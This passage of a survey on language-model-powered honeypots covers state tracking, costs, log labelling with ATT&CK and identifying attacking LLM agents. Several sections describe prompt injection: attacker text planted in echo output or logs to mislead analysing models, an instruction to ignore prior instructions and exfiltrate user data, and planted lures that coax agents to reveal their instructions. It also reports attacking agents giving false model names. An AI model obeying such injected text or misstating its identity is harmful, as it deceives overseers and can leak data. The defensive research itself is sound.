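The same list offers less protection against an instruction inside a valid command. An attacker can ask the shell to print a sentence with "echo", or give a file a name addressed to the model. Both are valid commands, and the model has to read the text to answer. Blocking them would make the decoy less realistic, since a real shell would print the sentence.

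LIMBOSH, a modular shell honeypot that Johnson, Hassing and colleagues presented in *A Modular Generative Honeypot Shell* (2024), checks both the model's input and its output. According to Bridges and colleagues, it transforms the input and then uses a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect prompt injection. Another component checks the output using a separate model context. The input check takes little compute because a random forest is far smaller than a language model. The output check needs another model call, but it can catch a reply that breaks character for any reason, including an injection that the classifier missed. Its separate context should also make it less exposed to the attacker's input, although the attacker may have influenced the reply it checks.

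An output check is useful even when nobody attacks the model itself. In Karimi's sample log for Galah, a visitor requests a file of Amazon cloud credentials, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro returns an access key that ends in the word "EXAMPLE". A simple rule could reject that reply before an attacker saw it.

The evidence for LIMBOSH is limited. Four security professionals attacked it and a real Ubuntu server without knowing that either was a honeypot, then rated both. Bridges and colleagues report that the honeypot came across as realistic. With four participants, this is encouraging at most, and the realism ratings do not measure how many injections the classifier stops. Guan and colleagues had only planned a defence of this kind.

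### What the open-source tools provide

In October 2025, Bridges and colleagues wrote that no open-source system combined all these components in an easily configured form. Three projects they discussed are the obvious candidates, but none appears to have fully achieved this since.

Beelzebub comes closest to the standard design. It is also under active development; Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source software, lists a release from September 2026. The owner of a Beelzebub decoy writes patterns that match incoming commands and assigns each pattern either a fixed reply or a plug-in such as the language model. These rules serve as the router and the deterministic responder. The source code also has switches for input checks, output checks and request rate limits, and it passes the session's history to the model. Beelzebub can keep logs locally or send them to other systems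 as structured events.

It appears to rely on that history for consistency and to keep no separate record of the imaginary machine's state. The two content checks each take a prompt, which suggests that a language model performs them. That would require extra model calls, and an injection could fool the checker too. The owner must also set up the routing. In the default SSH settings that NEC tried, the model writes every reply, and a sample configuration from Beelzebub uses a single catch-all pattern to send it every command. Someone who installs the program and changes nothing therefore gets something close to the early design, with a model call for every command.

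Galah handles only web traffic. Karimi's slides for the security conference hack.lu show a request passing through configured rules, a cache check and a lookup for known scanners before the program builds a prompt. The filter is reasonable, but his documentation from late 2024 describes no state manager and no screening for injected instructions. Karimi calls Galah a weekend project not intended for production use.

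Deutsche Telekom's T-Pot platform installs and runs many honeypots together, including Beelzebub and Galah. It makes them easier to deploy, but each one still works by itself, so T-Pot does not supply a component that they lack. Deutsche Telekom claims that with such systems the effort and risks of traditional high-interaction honeypots "are a thing of the past". That claim is hard to reconcile with Karimi's own description of Galah, or with two decoys that cannot actually download or run an attacker's file.

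Cowrie's experimental language-model mode is even simpler, and its documentation describes no filter or cache. The owner can set the maximum reply length, which defaults to 500 tokens, and can use a model on local hardware. As of October 2026, anyone who wants the whole design has to assemble it, most likely by starting from Beelzebub, writing the routing patterns, and adding a cache and a state manager.

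## Writing believable replies and keeping them consistent

The program sends each command that passes the filter to the model at the end of a much longer prompt. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, that prompt must contain everything the reply should agree with. Bridges and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues found four kinds of fault in model-written replies: unrecognized commands, wrong formatting, unbelievable content and contradictions with the session so far. Contradictions depend heavily on how the program keeps its records, so a more capable model alone does not remove them.

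### What goes into the prompt

HoneyGPT, the shell honeypot by Wang and colleagues, has one of the best-documented prompts. In *HoneyGPT* they build it from five parts:

1. The system prompt tells the model to act as a terminal, sets the output format and gives four or five worked examples.
2. The machine description lists the processor, graphics card, disk, operating system, users, open ports and services.
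3. The state register lists the changes that earlier commands made.
4. The history contains selected earlier commands with their replies.
5. The attacker's new command comes last.

The first two parts stay the same for the life of the decoy. They also supply facts that the model has no access to, such as the current time and when the imaginary machine last started. Without these facts, the model makes up its answer to a command such as "uptime".

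Wang and colleagues found that models gave more precise replies when given a more detailed description of the machine. Many developers have left out this detail. *Honeyval* criticises earlier tests because they often told the model only to simulate a Linux shell, without specifying an exact machine to check the replies against.

HoneyGPT prompts the model for three things about each command: what the terminal would print, what would change on the machine, and how serious the change is. The model returns all three answers in JSON, a structured text format, and the program sends only the terminal output to the attacker. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to work through intermediate steps. Guan and colleagues tested the technique on 50 attack sessions by counting how many commands each model handled before its first unbelievable reply. According to Bridges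 and colleagues, every model did much better with the technique than with a plain prompt. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and many newer ones reason in steps without being prompted to, so the gain from the prompt alone may now be smaller.

### Create, list, delete, list

Suppose an attacker in an empty folder creates a file, lists the folder, deletes the file and lists the folder again. The third column below shows what a model might print if it received only the current command.

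| Command | Output of a real shell | Possible output without a record | Recorded files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| touch notes.txt | nothing | nothing | notes.txt |
| ls | notes.txt | backup.sh, data, logs | notes.txt |
| rm notes.txt | nothing | nothing | none |
| ls | nothing | Desktop, Documents | none |

Each listing looks plausible alone, but together they expose the decoy. Sending the history, as shelLM does, shows the model that the attacker created and deleted the file. The model still has to work out the folder's current contents from the whole sequence every time. It may also copy the earlier listing, which is still in the prompt and includes notes.txt.

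LLMHoney, the SSH honeypot by Malhotra, keeps a virtual file system in a dictionary, which stores each item under a name. Creating a file adds an entry and deleting the file removes it, so ordinary code can answer "ls" by printing the current entries. When a command needs the model, the program adds the recorded state to the prompt. Malhotra writes that the replies stayed consistent with the recorded files and users, but the published measurements compare individual replies with real output and do not count contradictions. The paper also gives "ls" as an example of a command with a stored reply, but such a reply goes out of date as soon as a file changes.

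HoneyGPT leaves more of this work to the model. After "touch notes.txt", the model reports that the command created a file, and the program adds this to the state register. After "rm notes.txt", it adds the deletion. The prompt for the final "ls" therefore contains both changes.

Ordinary code records the effects of commands exactly if its programmer expected them, but it can miss the files that a loop or a downloaded script would create. A model can describe the effect of almost any command, but if the description is wrong, the program saves the mistake and repeats it in later prompts. A sensible design uses code to record simple file operations and the model only for the rest.

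A written record also lets several components share a session. HydraPoT, by Saengtong and colleagues, can pass commands to Cowrie, a local model or a hosted one. It records the working folder, files, installed software, users, security settings and services in one dictionary for each session. The researchers tested it with 29 pairs of commands, in which one component made a change and another was asked about it. The second component's answers matched those of a real Ubuntu machine in 15% to 79% of cases without the shared record, depending on the combination of components, and in all cases with it.

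The low scores are unsurprising because, without the record, the second component had to guess what had happened. The perfect scores show that the record passes on a single change correctly. They are weaker evidence about long sessions, since each test had only two commands, while the attack sessions that Saengtong and colleagues took them from averaged about 20.

HydraPoT does not update its record after a command that only reads information, because reading a file on a real machine changes nothing. But when a model answers "cat config.php", it invents the file's contents. If the program doesn't save that text, the attacker may see a different password the next time they read the file. A decoy therefore needs to store what the model invents as well as what the attacker changes.

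On a real server, a file created in one login is visible in another. HydraPoT's dictionary covers only one session, and shelLM saves its history by network address and username. An attacker could test for this by opening a second connection from another address and looking for a file created in the first. To pass, a decoy needs one record for the whole machine, but one intruder could then delete files before another finds them.

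### The cost of resending history

If the program resends the full history, the cost grows roughly with the square of the session's length. Let P be the fixed prompt, t the tokens in one turn and N the number of turns. Counting the current turn at full length, the total input is:

input = N × P + t × N × (N + 1) / 2

With a 1,000-token prompt and 150 tokens a turn, 50 turns use 50,000 tokens for the fixed prompt, which the program sends every turn, and 191,250 for the history, or about 241,000 in total. Keeping only the last ten turns, including the current one, reduces the history to 68,250 tokens and the total to about 118,000. The fixed prompt then makes up over two-fifths of the total.

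These figures are realistic. The full-history example averages about 4,800 input tokens per command. Saengtong and colleagues sent every command to a hosted model and used about 5,400 tokens per command, counting both input and output. Their 109 attack sessions cost $1.98 in total, less than two cents each. Cost is therefore a weak reason to shorten the history of an ordinary session. Floods of traffic, slower replies and the context window limit are better reasons.

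Keeping only the last ten turns is simple, but it discards older turns regardless of how useful they are. If an attacker changes a password in turn 3 and tries the new one in turn 20, the model no longer has a record of the change. Ragsdale and Boppana instead remove commands that had no effect on later replies. Saengtong and colleagues report that prompt and output management of this kind cut token use by up to 77%.

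*HoneyGPT* has the model rate each command's impact from 0, for reading information, to 4, for changes such as a new password. It multiplies every stored rating by a weakening factor after each turn, and when the prompt nears its limit, it removes the exchange with the lowest rating. If the factor were 0.9, a password change rated 4 would, after 14 turns, rank below a command that had just created a file, rated 1. HydraPoT borrows HoneyGPT's rating scale.

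The password change would survive in the state register, which keeps changes separately from the history, but the exact words the attacker saw would be lost. The method first discards replies to commands that only read information, because these have the lowest ratings, so it is likely to lose the details that the model invented. The published procedure also shortens only the history, so in a long enough session the register alone could fill the prompt unless the program merged entries, for example by deleting both records of a file that no longer exists.

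### HoneyGPT against Cowrie

Wang and colleagues first replayed 160 recorded attack sessions, containing 1,489 commands. Cowrie responded throughout 82% of the sessions, HoneyGPT with GPT-3.5 throughout 94%, and HoneyGPT with GPT-4 throughout 99%. Any reply counted, including an error message, as long as the honeypot did not crash. The test therefore measured whether the honeypots kept running, and the results are little evidence of whether an attacker would believe them.

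HoneyGPT, using GPT-4, then ran on the internet alongside Cowrie. One version of the paper describes a four-week deployment in which HoneyGPT captured eleven kinds of action that Cowrie did not, under six ATT&CK techniques. Another version describes a three-month deployment and reports six such kinds of action under five techniques. Both describe attackers going further with HoneyGPT than with Cowrie, for example by examining the machine's graphics card, listing its network neighbours and running disguised scripts.

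The comparison favoured HoneyGPT for reasons unrelated to its language model. Wang and colleagues configured it as a powerful computer to attract cryptocurrency miners, while Cowrie ran with its default settings, which attackers can recognise. Attackers may have sent some of the extra commands, especially those about graphics cards, because of the advertised hardware. A Cowrie decoy that advertised the same hardware and used custom banners would have made a fairer comparison.

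In one case, an intruder searched the list of running programs for the word "miner" to find rival mining software. The intruder left when Cowrie showed no match but continued when HoneyGPT showed one. A real server without mining software would also have shown no match, so the longer session came from giving the intruder what they wanted. In the replay test, more attacks succeeded on HoneyGPT than on a real operating system.

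That is useful for collecting attack methods from scripts, but a careful attacker can easily check for a honeypot by trying something that ought to fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes return normal-looking output for a mistaken command. They also found that some scripts ran the same sequence whatever the honeypot replied.

### Choosing and adapting a model

The owner can pay for a hosted model or run an open-weight model locally. According to Bridges and colleagues' summary of the research up to October 2025, hosted models are better for realism, while local ones are better for privacy and usually speed. A hosted provider sees everything the attacker types, and its model may refuse to simulate some commands. Even with GPT-4, HoneyGPT occasionally had this problem with malicious downloads or deletions. A local model avoids sending the session to a provider, but the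 owner has to supply the hardware.

Most published comparisons use models that are now several generations old. In 2025, for example, Malhotra measured how often 13 models hallucinated, meaning that they gave invented or wrong output. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, compared with 12.9% for Gemini 2.0. But Gemini's replies were much closer to the real output on all three similarity scores reported with the hallucination rate. A low hallucination rate alone was therefore a poor guide to which model made the better shell, and the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

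In 2026, Saengtong and colleagues tested a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B on a desktop computer and DeepSeek-V4 Flash as a hosted service. They ran 2,179 commands from attack sessions and compared each reply with that of a real Ubuntu machine.

| System | Average text similarity (cosine, 0 to 1) | Exact matches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.574 | 25.4% | about $0 |
| Local Qwen3.5-9B | 0.594 | 22.6% | $0.017 |
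| Hosted DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.699 | 31.1% | $1.98 |
| HydraPoT, using all three | 0.662 | 28.6% | $0.54 |

Exact matching is a harsh test, because a believable reply can have a different time or process number. But the local model also barely improved on Cowrie's similarity score, and it produced fewer exact matches than Cowrie. The hosted model was clearly better, and HydraPoT kept much of that advantage while sending it only the 531 commands with the largest effects on the machine. GPT-5 rated each reply's realism from 1 to 5 and scored HydraPoT 0.25 points below the hosted model. For a shell decoy, these results favour a mixed system over a small local model used alone without further training.

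Prompting is the quickest way to adapt any model. It works well for Linux shells, which appear often in training data, and less well for obscure protocols. Jiménez Román, Almenares-Mendoza and Sánchez-Macián (2025), in *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot*, tried prompting for LDAP, a protocol that organisations use to look up staff accounts and check logins. A few examples in the prompt were enough for very simple requests, but the model failed on more complex ones.

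They therefore fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. For training data, they filled a real LDAP server with invented users, sent it requests and recorded 328 examples of the traffic. They tested the model on 65 requests for an organisation that was not in the training data. Fine-tuning raised the share of replies with the right structure, meaning the correct type of response for the request and nothing extra, from 51% to 100%. Completeness rose from 10% to 81%. For a search, completeness depends on how many entries the model returns and whether it closes the list properly.

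These are large gains from little data, but they are mainly in the form of the replies. The completeness score counts entries without checking their contents, and it is based on 23 searches. The honeypot also had no session memory, so repeating a search could return different people. The real server that produced the training data would have answered consistently. Unlike that server, the model can invent a directory for any organisation, and it leaves no real LDAP server to break into. Storing each invented directory and letting code search it would keep these advantages and remove the contradictions.

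Fine-tuning also copies the faults of its training data. According to Bridges and colleagues, *LLM Honeypot* (Otal and Canbaz, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on commands and replies from Cowrie, and the model's output became more similar to Cowrie's. This confirms that the training worked, but not that the decoy became more convincing, because Cowrie's replies are themselves an imitation that attackers have learned to recognise. Recordings from real machines would make better training data.

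Jiménez Román and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. One table of weights, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and r columns and A with r rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapted model uses W + BA. If r is 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

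Adapters this small would make it practical to use a separate one for each protocol, but this is still mostly a proposal. VelLMes, the successor to shelLM, instead switches prompts to cover SSH, MySQL, POP3 and HTTP, and was tested on 89 people.

Retrieval looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Bridges and colleagues describe a web honeypot by Sezgin and Boyacı that searches a database of requests and responses for examples to guide its reply. Retrieval suits facts that the owner wants to change without retraining, such as a product's error messages. It can't replace the state record, because old examples don't show what the current attacker has done.

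### Where simulation fails

*Don't Stop Believin'* (Weber, Feger and Pilgermann, 2024) reports the least encouraging test of individual replies. Five computer science graduate students judged more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 replies to 230 basic commands and found only 52% convincing, according to Bridges and colleagues. The experts in the shelLM study accepted about four in five replies from the same family of models. The two studies used different commands, prompts and judges, so neither figure is a general success rate for GPT-3.5, let alone for a current model.

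The kinds of failure that Weber and colleagues identified are more useful today. Long and compound commands were particularly difficult. For example, a chained command might read a file, select the lines containing a word and print only how many there are. To answer correctly, the model needs the file's full text and must count the lines without showing its work. A better model can count more reliably, and a state record can supply the text, so this failure should become rarer.

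Other failures come from the design of the decoy. Most LLM-powered shells wait for a complete line, send it to the model and print the reply. But Tab completion needs a response before the line is finished, the editor vim redraws the screen after each keystroke, and top updates its display without any input. A model that takes three seconds to reply cannot keep up. Ordinary code can complete file names from the recorded files and refresh a table of processes, but an editor needs an emulator or the real program.

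Faster models, faster hardware and limits on reply length all reduce delays. Jiménez Román and colleagues allowed many tokens for a broad search but few for a login response, which kept the short replies quick. But some commands must take a particular length of time, so the program needs a real timer. HoneyGPT recorded attackers using "sleep", which should pause the shell for a set period. Ignoring that command can reveal the honeypot.

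| What the attacker tries | Can a better model fix it? | What else the decoy needs |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual or misspelt command | Mostly | A list of installed programs |
| A chain of commands on one file | Mostly | The file's stored contents |
| The same question twice | Partly | A record of invented replies |
| The checksum of a known text | Not reliably | Code that computes it |
| A timed pause | No | A real timer |
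| Tab completion, vim or top | No | Code that handles keystrokes and screen updates |
| Downloading and running a file | No | An isolated machine with controlled egress |

The inability to run an attacker's file is the most expensive gap to close, because running it safely requires an isolated machine, which is itself a high-interaction honeypot. The owner could start the machine only when a session needs it, but the attacker would expect to find the same files and users there. The program would have to copy its whole record, including everything the model had invented, to the real machine before running the command. Transferring this information can be difficult even between simulated components. Saengtong and colleagues could pass changes from Cowrie to a model but not back, because their version of Cowrie could not load the shared record.

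## Turning recorded sessions into threat intelligence

A security team wants to know what an attacker was after, whether the attack is new and what to look for on its real machines. A honeypot's raw log shows none of this directly. Someone has to group the log lines into sessions, set aside the repeats, label what remains and turn the result into an alert or a detection rule.

A session described in *LogPrécis* (Boffa, Drago and colleagues, 2023) is a useful example to follow through these steps. It comes from a network of more than 50 Cowrie honeypots at universities and companies, and belongs to a campaign called DOTA, which installs cryptocurrency miners. The intruder's script changed the password of root, the administrator's account, to a random string. Later it wrote "root diablo", the login that had let it in, to a file called /tmp/up.txt.

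### Grouping and removing repeats

Web requests have no clear start and end like the login and logout of an SSH session, so the analyst must choose a rule for grouping them into sessions. For their imitation of Ollama, Elzer and colleagues grouped requests with the same network address and User-Agent (the name a client program gives for itself), and closed the session after 30 minutes without a request. This rule splits an attack into several sessions if the attacker changes address, which may be common. About 65% of the addresses they recorded contacted only one of the four decoys, and one explanation they offer is that campaigns spread their requests over pools of addresses.

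In an LLM-powered honeypot, the recorded session should also include the calls to the model. *Honeypots and beyond* (Miłostan and Ślusarczyk, 2026) describes a group of honeypots that monitors both the sessions and the model calls to look for visitors who left after an unrealistic reply. Such a visitor may have noticed the fault, or may have been a script that had reached its last command.

The DOTA script used a new random password each time, so exact matching fails, as it did for the SANS analyst. Boffa and colleagues found that about 90% of the distinct words in attack logs appeared only once, mostly because attackers randomise names and passwords. Their two main datasets contained 393,522 unique sessions, too many to read.

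The program LogPrécis labels every word of a session with an ATT&CK tactic and uses the sequence of labels as the session's fingerprint. For example, a session that downloads a file, runs it and deletes it might have eight words, counting the semicolons. LogPrécis labels the first five as Execution and the last three as Defence Evasion. Changing the file name or server address doesn't change the fingerprint.

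The method reduced the two datasets to 2,932 fingerprints. The DOTA session had the same 138-word fingerprint as more than 30,000 others. Comparing these sessions word by word showed that word 10, the new password, was different every time, while word 105, the password the script had used to log in, sometimes repeated.

New fingerprints can also reveal new attacks. One of the datasets usually produced five to ten new fingerprints a day, but about 70 appeared on 9 December 2022, and 68 of them included sessions with a previously unseen command called lockr. The reports on this attack that Boffa and colleagues cite date from April and May 2023, so they argue that LogPrécis would have detected it months earlier. But they found the spike in retrospect, and their finding doesn't show how many of the other new fingerprints would have been worth investigating.

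Attackers could also manipulate the fingerprints. A fingerprint depends on the exact number of words, so adding a few meaningless words to a script gives it a new fingerprint and triggers another alert. Boffa and colleagues acknowledge that quite different attacks can share a fingerprint, and that an attacker could deliberately imitate a familiar one.

### How accurate the labels are

LogPrécis uses CodeBERT, a language model of about 130 million parameters that Microsoft trained on program code. Boffa and colleagues first trained it to fill in hidden words in about 20,000 unlabelled shell scripts, then fine-tuned it on sessions that experts had labelled. The program splits a long session into parts of up to 14 commands and adds the two commands before and after each part as context, because one command can serve several aims. For example, an attacker may use "rm", which deletes files, to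 remove the owner's SSH keys before installing others (Persistence), a firewall's settings (Impact) or traces of the attack (Defence Evasion).

The best version of LogPrécis labelled 91.2% of tokens correctly. Bridges and colleagues describe this as over 90% accuracy in labelling each command, but versions trained to label whole commands scored between 87.7% and 90.9%. Discovery, meaning looking around the system, accounted for 53% of the words in the labelled sessions, so a program that labelled everything "Discovery" would be right about half the time. LogPrécis got the whole sequence of tactics right, ignoring repeats, in 66.9% of sessions, so an analyst would find at least one mistake in about a third of them.

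*Honeypot and Generative AI* (Gizzarelli, 2024) presents SYNAPSE, a decoy that imitates a Linux terminal and a MySQL database and has an add-on that maps its logs to ATT&CK. According to Bridges and colleagues, the add-on achieved 75% precision and 68% recall, meaning that a quarter of the labels it gave were wrong and it missed about a third of those it should have given. They say the test used real-world attack data, but the figures appear to come from an experiment in which an AI tool attacked the decoy with preselected techniques, so they may not apply to ordinary internet traffic.

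Other researchers have simply prompted a large model. According to Bridges and colleagues, Ozkok and colleagues had GPT-4 label honeypot logs with ATT&CK techniques, and Badran and Niazi had GPT-4o assign one of five labels to web requests.

| System | What it labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogPrécis | The tactic of each token in a shell session | Accuracy | 91.2% |
| LogPrécis | The sequence of tactics in a shell session | Sessions with no mistake | 66.9% |
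| SYNAPSE's add-on | Honeypot logs, using ATT&CK | Precision and recall | 75% and 68% |
| GPT-4 (Ozkok and colleagues) | Honeypot logs, using ATT&CK techniques | Accuracy | 72.46% |
| GPT-4o (Badran and Niazi) | Web requests, using five labels | Accuracy | 87% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each system was tested on different data. LogPrécis also had an easier task, since it chooses among seven classes rather than ATT&CK's much more numerous techniques.

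Comparisons on the same data are more useful. Boffa and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on their labelled sessions. It got the whole sequence right in 56.0% of sessions, took 68 seconds compared with CodeBERT's 2.9, and cost $105.65 to train and test. An older technique, Word2Vec with a random forest, got only 5% right, because Word2Vec represents a word the same way wherever it appears.

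Bridges and colleagues describe another study, in which Daniel and colleagues assigned ATT&CK techniques to rules for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for known attack patterns. Language models could explain their choices, but conventional classifiers were consistently more accurate. A Snort rule describes a single pattern, so surrounding context may matter less than it does in a shell session. Both studies suggest that a small model trained for the task can beat a large general one, although current models might do better than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

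### Why labels are disputed and scarce

A tactic is the attacker's aim, but the log contains only the attacker's actions. LogPrécis treats a changed password as Persistence because it helps the intruder keep control of the machine. But the change also locks out the owner, so another analyst could reasonably call it Impact. Bridges and colleagues quote a review by Jiang and colleagues that calls this kind of mapping subjective and often prone to bias.

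Elzer and colleagues had the same difficulty when they sorted their recordings using MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks that involve AI systems. They listed attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder under Execution, Discovery and Collection. They also recorded Initial Access, a label that reflects the decoy's design as much as the attacker's behavior, because the decoy let every visitor in without a password.

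The experts who labelled the sessions for LogPrécis found it hard to decide where one tactic ended and the next began. The program was also less accurate near these boundaries, scoring 82% right beside them and 90% farther away. Because experts can disagree about such labels, a high score partly measures how closely a program matches one team's labelling habits.

Labelling is also slow. Boffa and colleagues needed three experts to label 360 sessions and two more to supervise and settle conflicts. This produced 17,715 labelled words, while the two datasets they wanted to analyse contained about 45 million. They measured accuracy only on sessions held back from the labelled set, so the error rate on the larger datasets is unknown.

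The model has few examples of rare tactics to learn from. For example, only about 450 of the labelled words belonged to the Impact tactic. Honeypots typically don't record lateral movement, in which an intruder moves on to other machines, so the researchers added sessions from published attacks.

Bridges and colleagues suggest running attacking agents against decoys in a closed environment to generate labelled sessions. An agent's plan could provide a label for each command with little extra effort. But a model trained on these sessions would learn how those agents attack, and its accuracy on human intruders would need to be tested separately.

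### From a label to a detection rule

The team could base a detection rule on the words that stayed the same across the DOTA sessions. For example, it could raise an alert whenever a program on a real server writes to /tmp/up.txt, and ignore the random password. This rule is precise, but it stops working if the attacker renames the file. Boffa and colleagues first saw this version of the script on 14 August 2019 and last saw it on 5 December, by which time they had already recorded a second version. The tactic labels are less precise but stay useful for longer, because the team can use them to watch for any unexpected change to the root password, whatever the script calls its files.

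Some researchers have automated this step. According to Bridges and colleagues, Owezarski used anomalies in honeypot traffic to infer filtering rules for intrusion-detection systems. Lanka and colleagues instead turned the recorded commands into a reference library for live detection:

1. A language model writes a plain description of what each recorded attack command does.
2. The system stores the attack commands as vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings.
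3. When somebody types a command on a live server, the system looks for similar entries in the store.
4. GPT-4o receives a prompt based on this comparison and decides whether the command is malicious.

The store can match commands that are worded differently from the recorded ones, and the owner can add new attacks without retraining a model. But the store is much harder to use on a live server than on a honeypot. Most of what LogPrécis labelled was Discovery, which includes checking a machine's processor, users and running programs. These commands are suspicious on a honeypot, but administrators run them routinely on real servers.

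Even a small error rate would then produce many false alarms. Suppose users type 10,000 commands a day on a server and ten are malicious. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve is real. The system therefore needs examples of normal work on the same server, which a honeypot cannot provide.

A live detector also has to decide before the attack is over, when the later commands that LogPrécis uses as context are not yet available. Bridges and colleagues therefore suggest testing models that read only earlier commands. They also propose using the novelty of the labelled behaviour as a signal for reconfiguring the honeypot.

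### When the attacker writes the log

Nearly all the text in a honeypot's log comes from the attacker or the decoy's replies. The attacker could use "echo" to print a sentence saying the session is an authorised test and the analyst should mark it as harmless. A language model that later summarises the log might follow that instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction reaches the model through material that somebody gives it to read. A filter in front of the decoy's own model doesn't solve the problem, because the log must keep the blocked text as evidence.

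A log can expose the model analysing it to malicious instructions even if the attacker didn't know a model would read it. Elzer and colleagues recorded a request to create a model whose built-in instructions told it to ignore all earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. This was presumably aimed at the new model and its users, and Elzer and colleagues report no indirect prompt injection in their data. But a model analysing this log would still receive the instruction.

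The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the analysing model can do. If the model only labels sessions, the instruction might hide one attack. Bridges and colleagues would like honeypots to feed their findings automatically to live defences, where an injected instruction could make the defender block a customer's address. A retrieval store might also save the instruction and add it to a new prompt every time somebody types a similar command.

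Attackers can also falsify the data without addressing a model. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that they could overwrite the banner and inventory values of GasPot, the imitation tank gauge, so its owner would collect false information. An intruder could also type an administrator's usual commands into a honeypot whose sessions go into a retrieval store. The live detector might then flag the administrator.

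HIVE-AI, which Yáñez and Tobón published in September 2026, is designed to protect the analysis itself. According to Elzer and colleagues, it imitates five language-model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and passes the recorded requests through a multi-stage analysis pipeline hardened against indirect prompt injection. In 20 days at a single site, it collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses. The pipeline therefore had real hostile traffic to work on, but these counts don't measure how often an injection would get through. Digital Futures' *CORTEX*, a project on generating threat intelligence with language models, goes further and aims for honeypots that are "immune to AI-based attacks", which is ambitious given how prompt injection works.

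Limiting the model's output is a more dependable protection. LogPrécis can return only one of seven labels for each token, so hostile text can cause a wrong label but cannot make it leak data or run a tool. A model that writes free-text summaries needs tighter limits on its access. The owner can run it without tools or a network connection and have a person approve each new rule before it takes effect. Ordinary code can also check the model's output against records that the attacker's typing cannot change, for example by confirming that an address the model proposes to block connected to the honeypot.

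## Identifying and diverting attacks by LLM agents

The labels in a log describe what an intruder did, but they don't show whether a person, a script or a language model chose the commands. Decoy owners have reason to find out, because real attackers now use LLM agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by Google and Microsoft on ARTEX, an open-source framework in which several agents attack a target together. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and by late August criminals and spies were using it, in some cases gaining privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim. Its author withdrew it in October after the abuse, but Roh and colleagues still had a copy for their experiments, so attackers presumably have copies too.

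In another campaign, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team identified both the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent). According to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), the team could do so because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. The owner of a decoy normally sees only the requests that reach it, not the attacker's files.

Public honeypots are a poor measure of how common such attacks are. Reworr and Volkov published their count of eight potential agents in January 2025, a year and a half before ARTEX appeared. Their decoys had ten internet addresses and inviting names such as gov-defense-dev.il, but offered only SSH, so agents that attack websites would not appear in the count.

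### An instruction and a stopwatch

Reworr and Volkov combine their planted cat8193 instruction with reply timing. One version of the test works as follows:

1. The visitor types "uname", a common command that prints the system's name. The output includes an extra line saying that cat8193 takes the name of the first US president as its key.
2. A visitor who has understood the line may type "cat8193 /Washington".
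3. The honeypot replies with a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose and goals, in the hope that an agent will reveal its instructions.
4. The researchers check the visitor's response times against the 1.7-second threshold.

A visitor that follows the planted instruction counts as a potential agent, and one that also responds quickly enough counts as a confirmed agent. Speed alone would not distinguish agents from scripted bots, most of which were just as fast. The time threshold came from tests of agents running GPT-4o. An agent that reasons for longer or pauses on purpose would miss the threshold and look like a person.

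Newer models also recognise the trick. Pasquini and colleagues planted a similar message on a decoy server, asking the agent to report its model to a certain address. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its model's real name. The agents did send 27 reports, which were empty or gave false names, so the message could still reveal that the visitor was an agent. But the message also made the agents suspicious. In 21 runs, the agent had not seen the lab's own name for the machine, which contained the word "trap". In all 21, the agent called the message a prompt injection, and in 12 it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap because of the message.

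*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes a marker that works without giving the model an instruction. The defender adds an unusual character to a password so that a person copying it from a text editor and a model reproducing it will enter different strings. The defender can then tell from the login attempt whether a person or a model read the file. Some characters worked on all four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, some harnesses remove or replace invisible characters before the model receives the text, which could erase the difference.

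### Working out the model and the harness

If defenders knew which model and harness an attacker uses, they could track that setup across several attacks and test their defences against it. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services, which they call shibboleth traps, that require an agent to provide evidence of its model and harness before it can get something the attacker wants. One imitates a server for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and offers the keys for deploying software at electrical substations.

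To open a session, the agent must state which model it is running. Agents often give a false name first, usually that of a retired model. The server rejects well-known false names and asks again. Across three traps, the first name given was correct in 76% of runs, while the first properly formed name that was not on a list of common false names was correct in 89%.

The agent must then write short work documents, such as an operator's log entry and a note on how to undo the change. A program compares their style with samples from known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. Each known model m has a similar list, T, made from earlier runs. The program chooses the model with the highest value of:

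cos(f − μ, T − μ)

Here μ is the average over all the samples, so subtracting it removes what the models have in common. The cosine measures how closely the remaining patterns match. Adding a new model takes only a few sample runs.

Style alone identified the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on the MCP trap and 54% on a second trap, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using the stated name when it was valid, and style otherwise, raised accuracy to 91% and 92%. Accuracy stayed within a point of these figures when the researchers tested a harness or type of task that they had left out of the samples, mainly because stated names need no samples. The figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the traps on the five models that were hardest to tell apart and also included those models in the final test.

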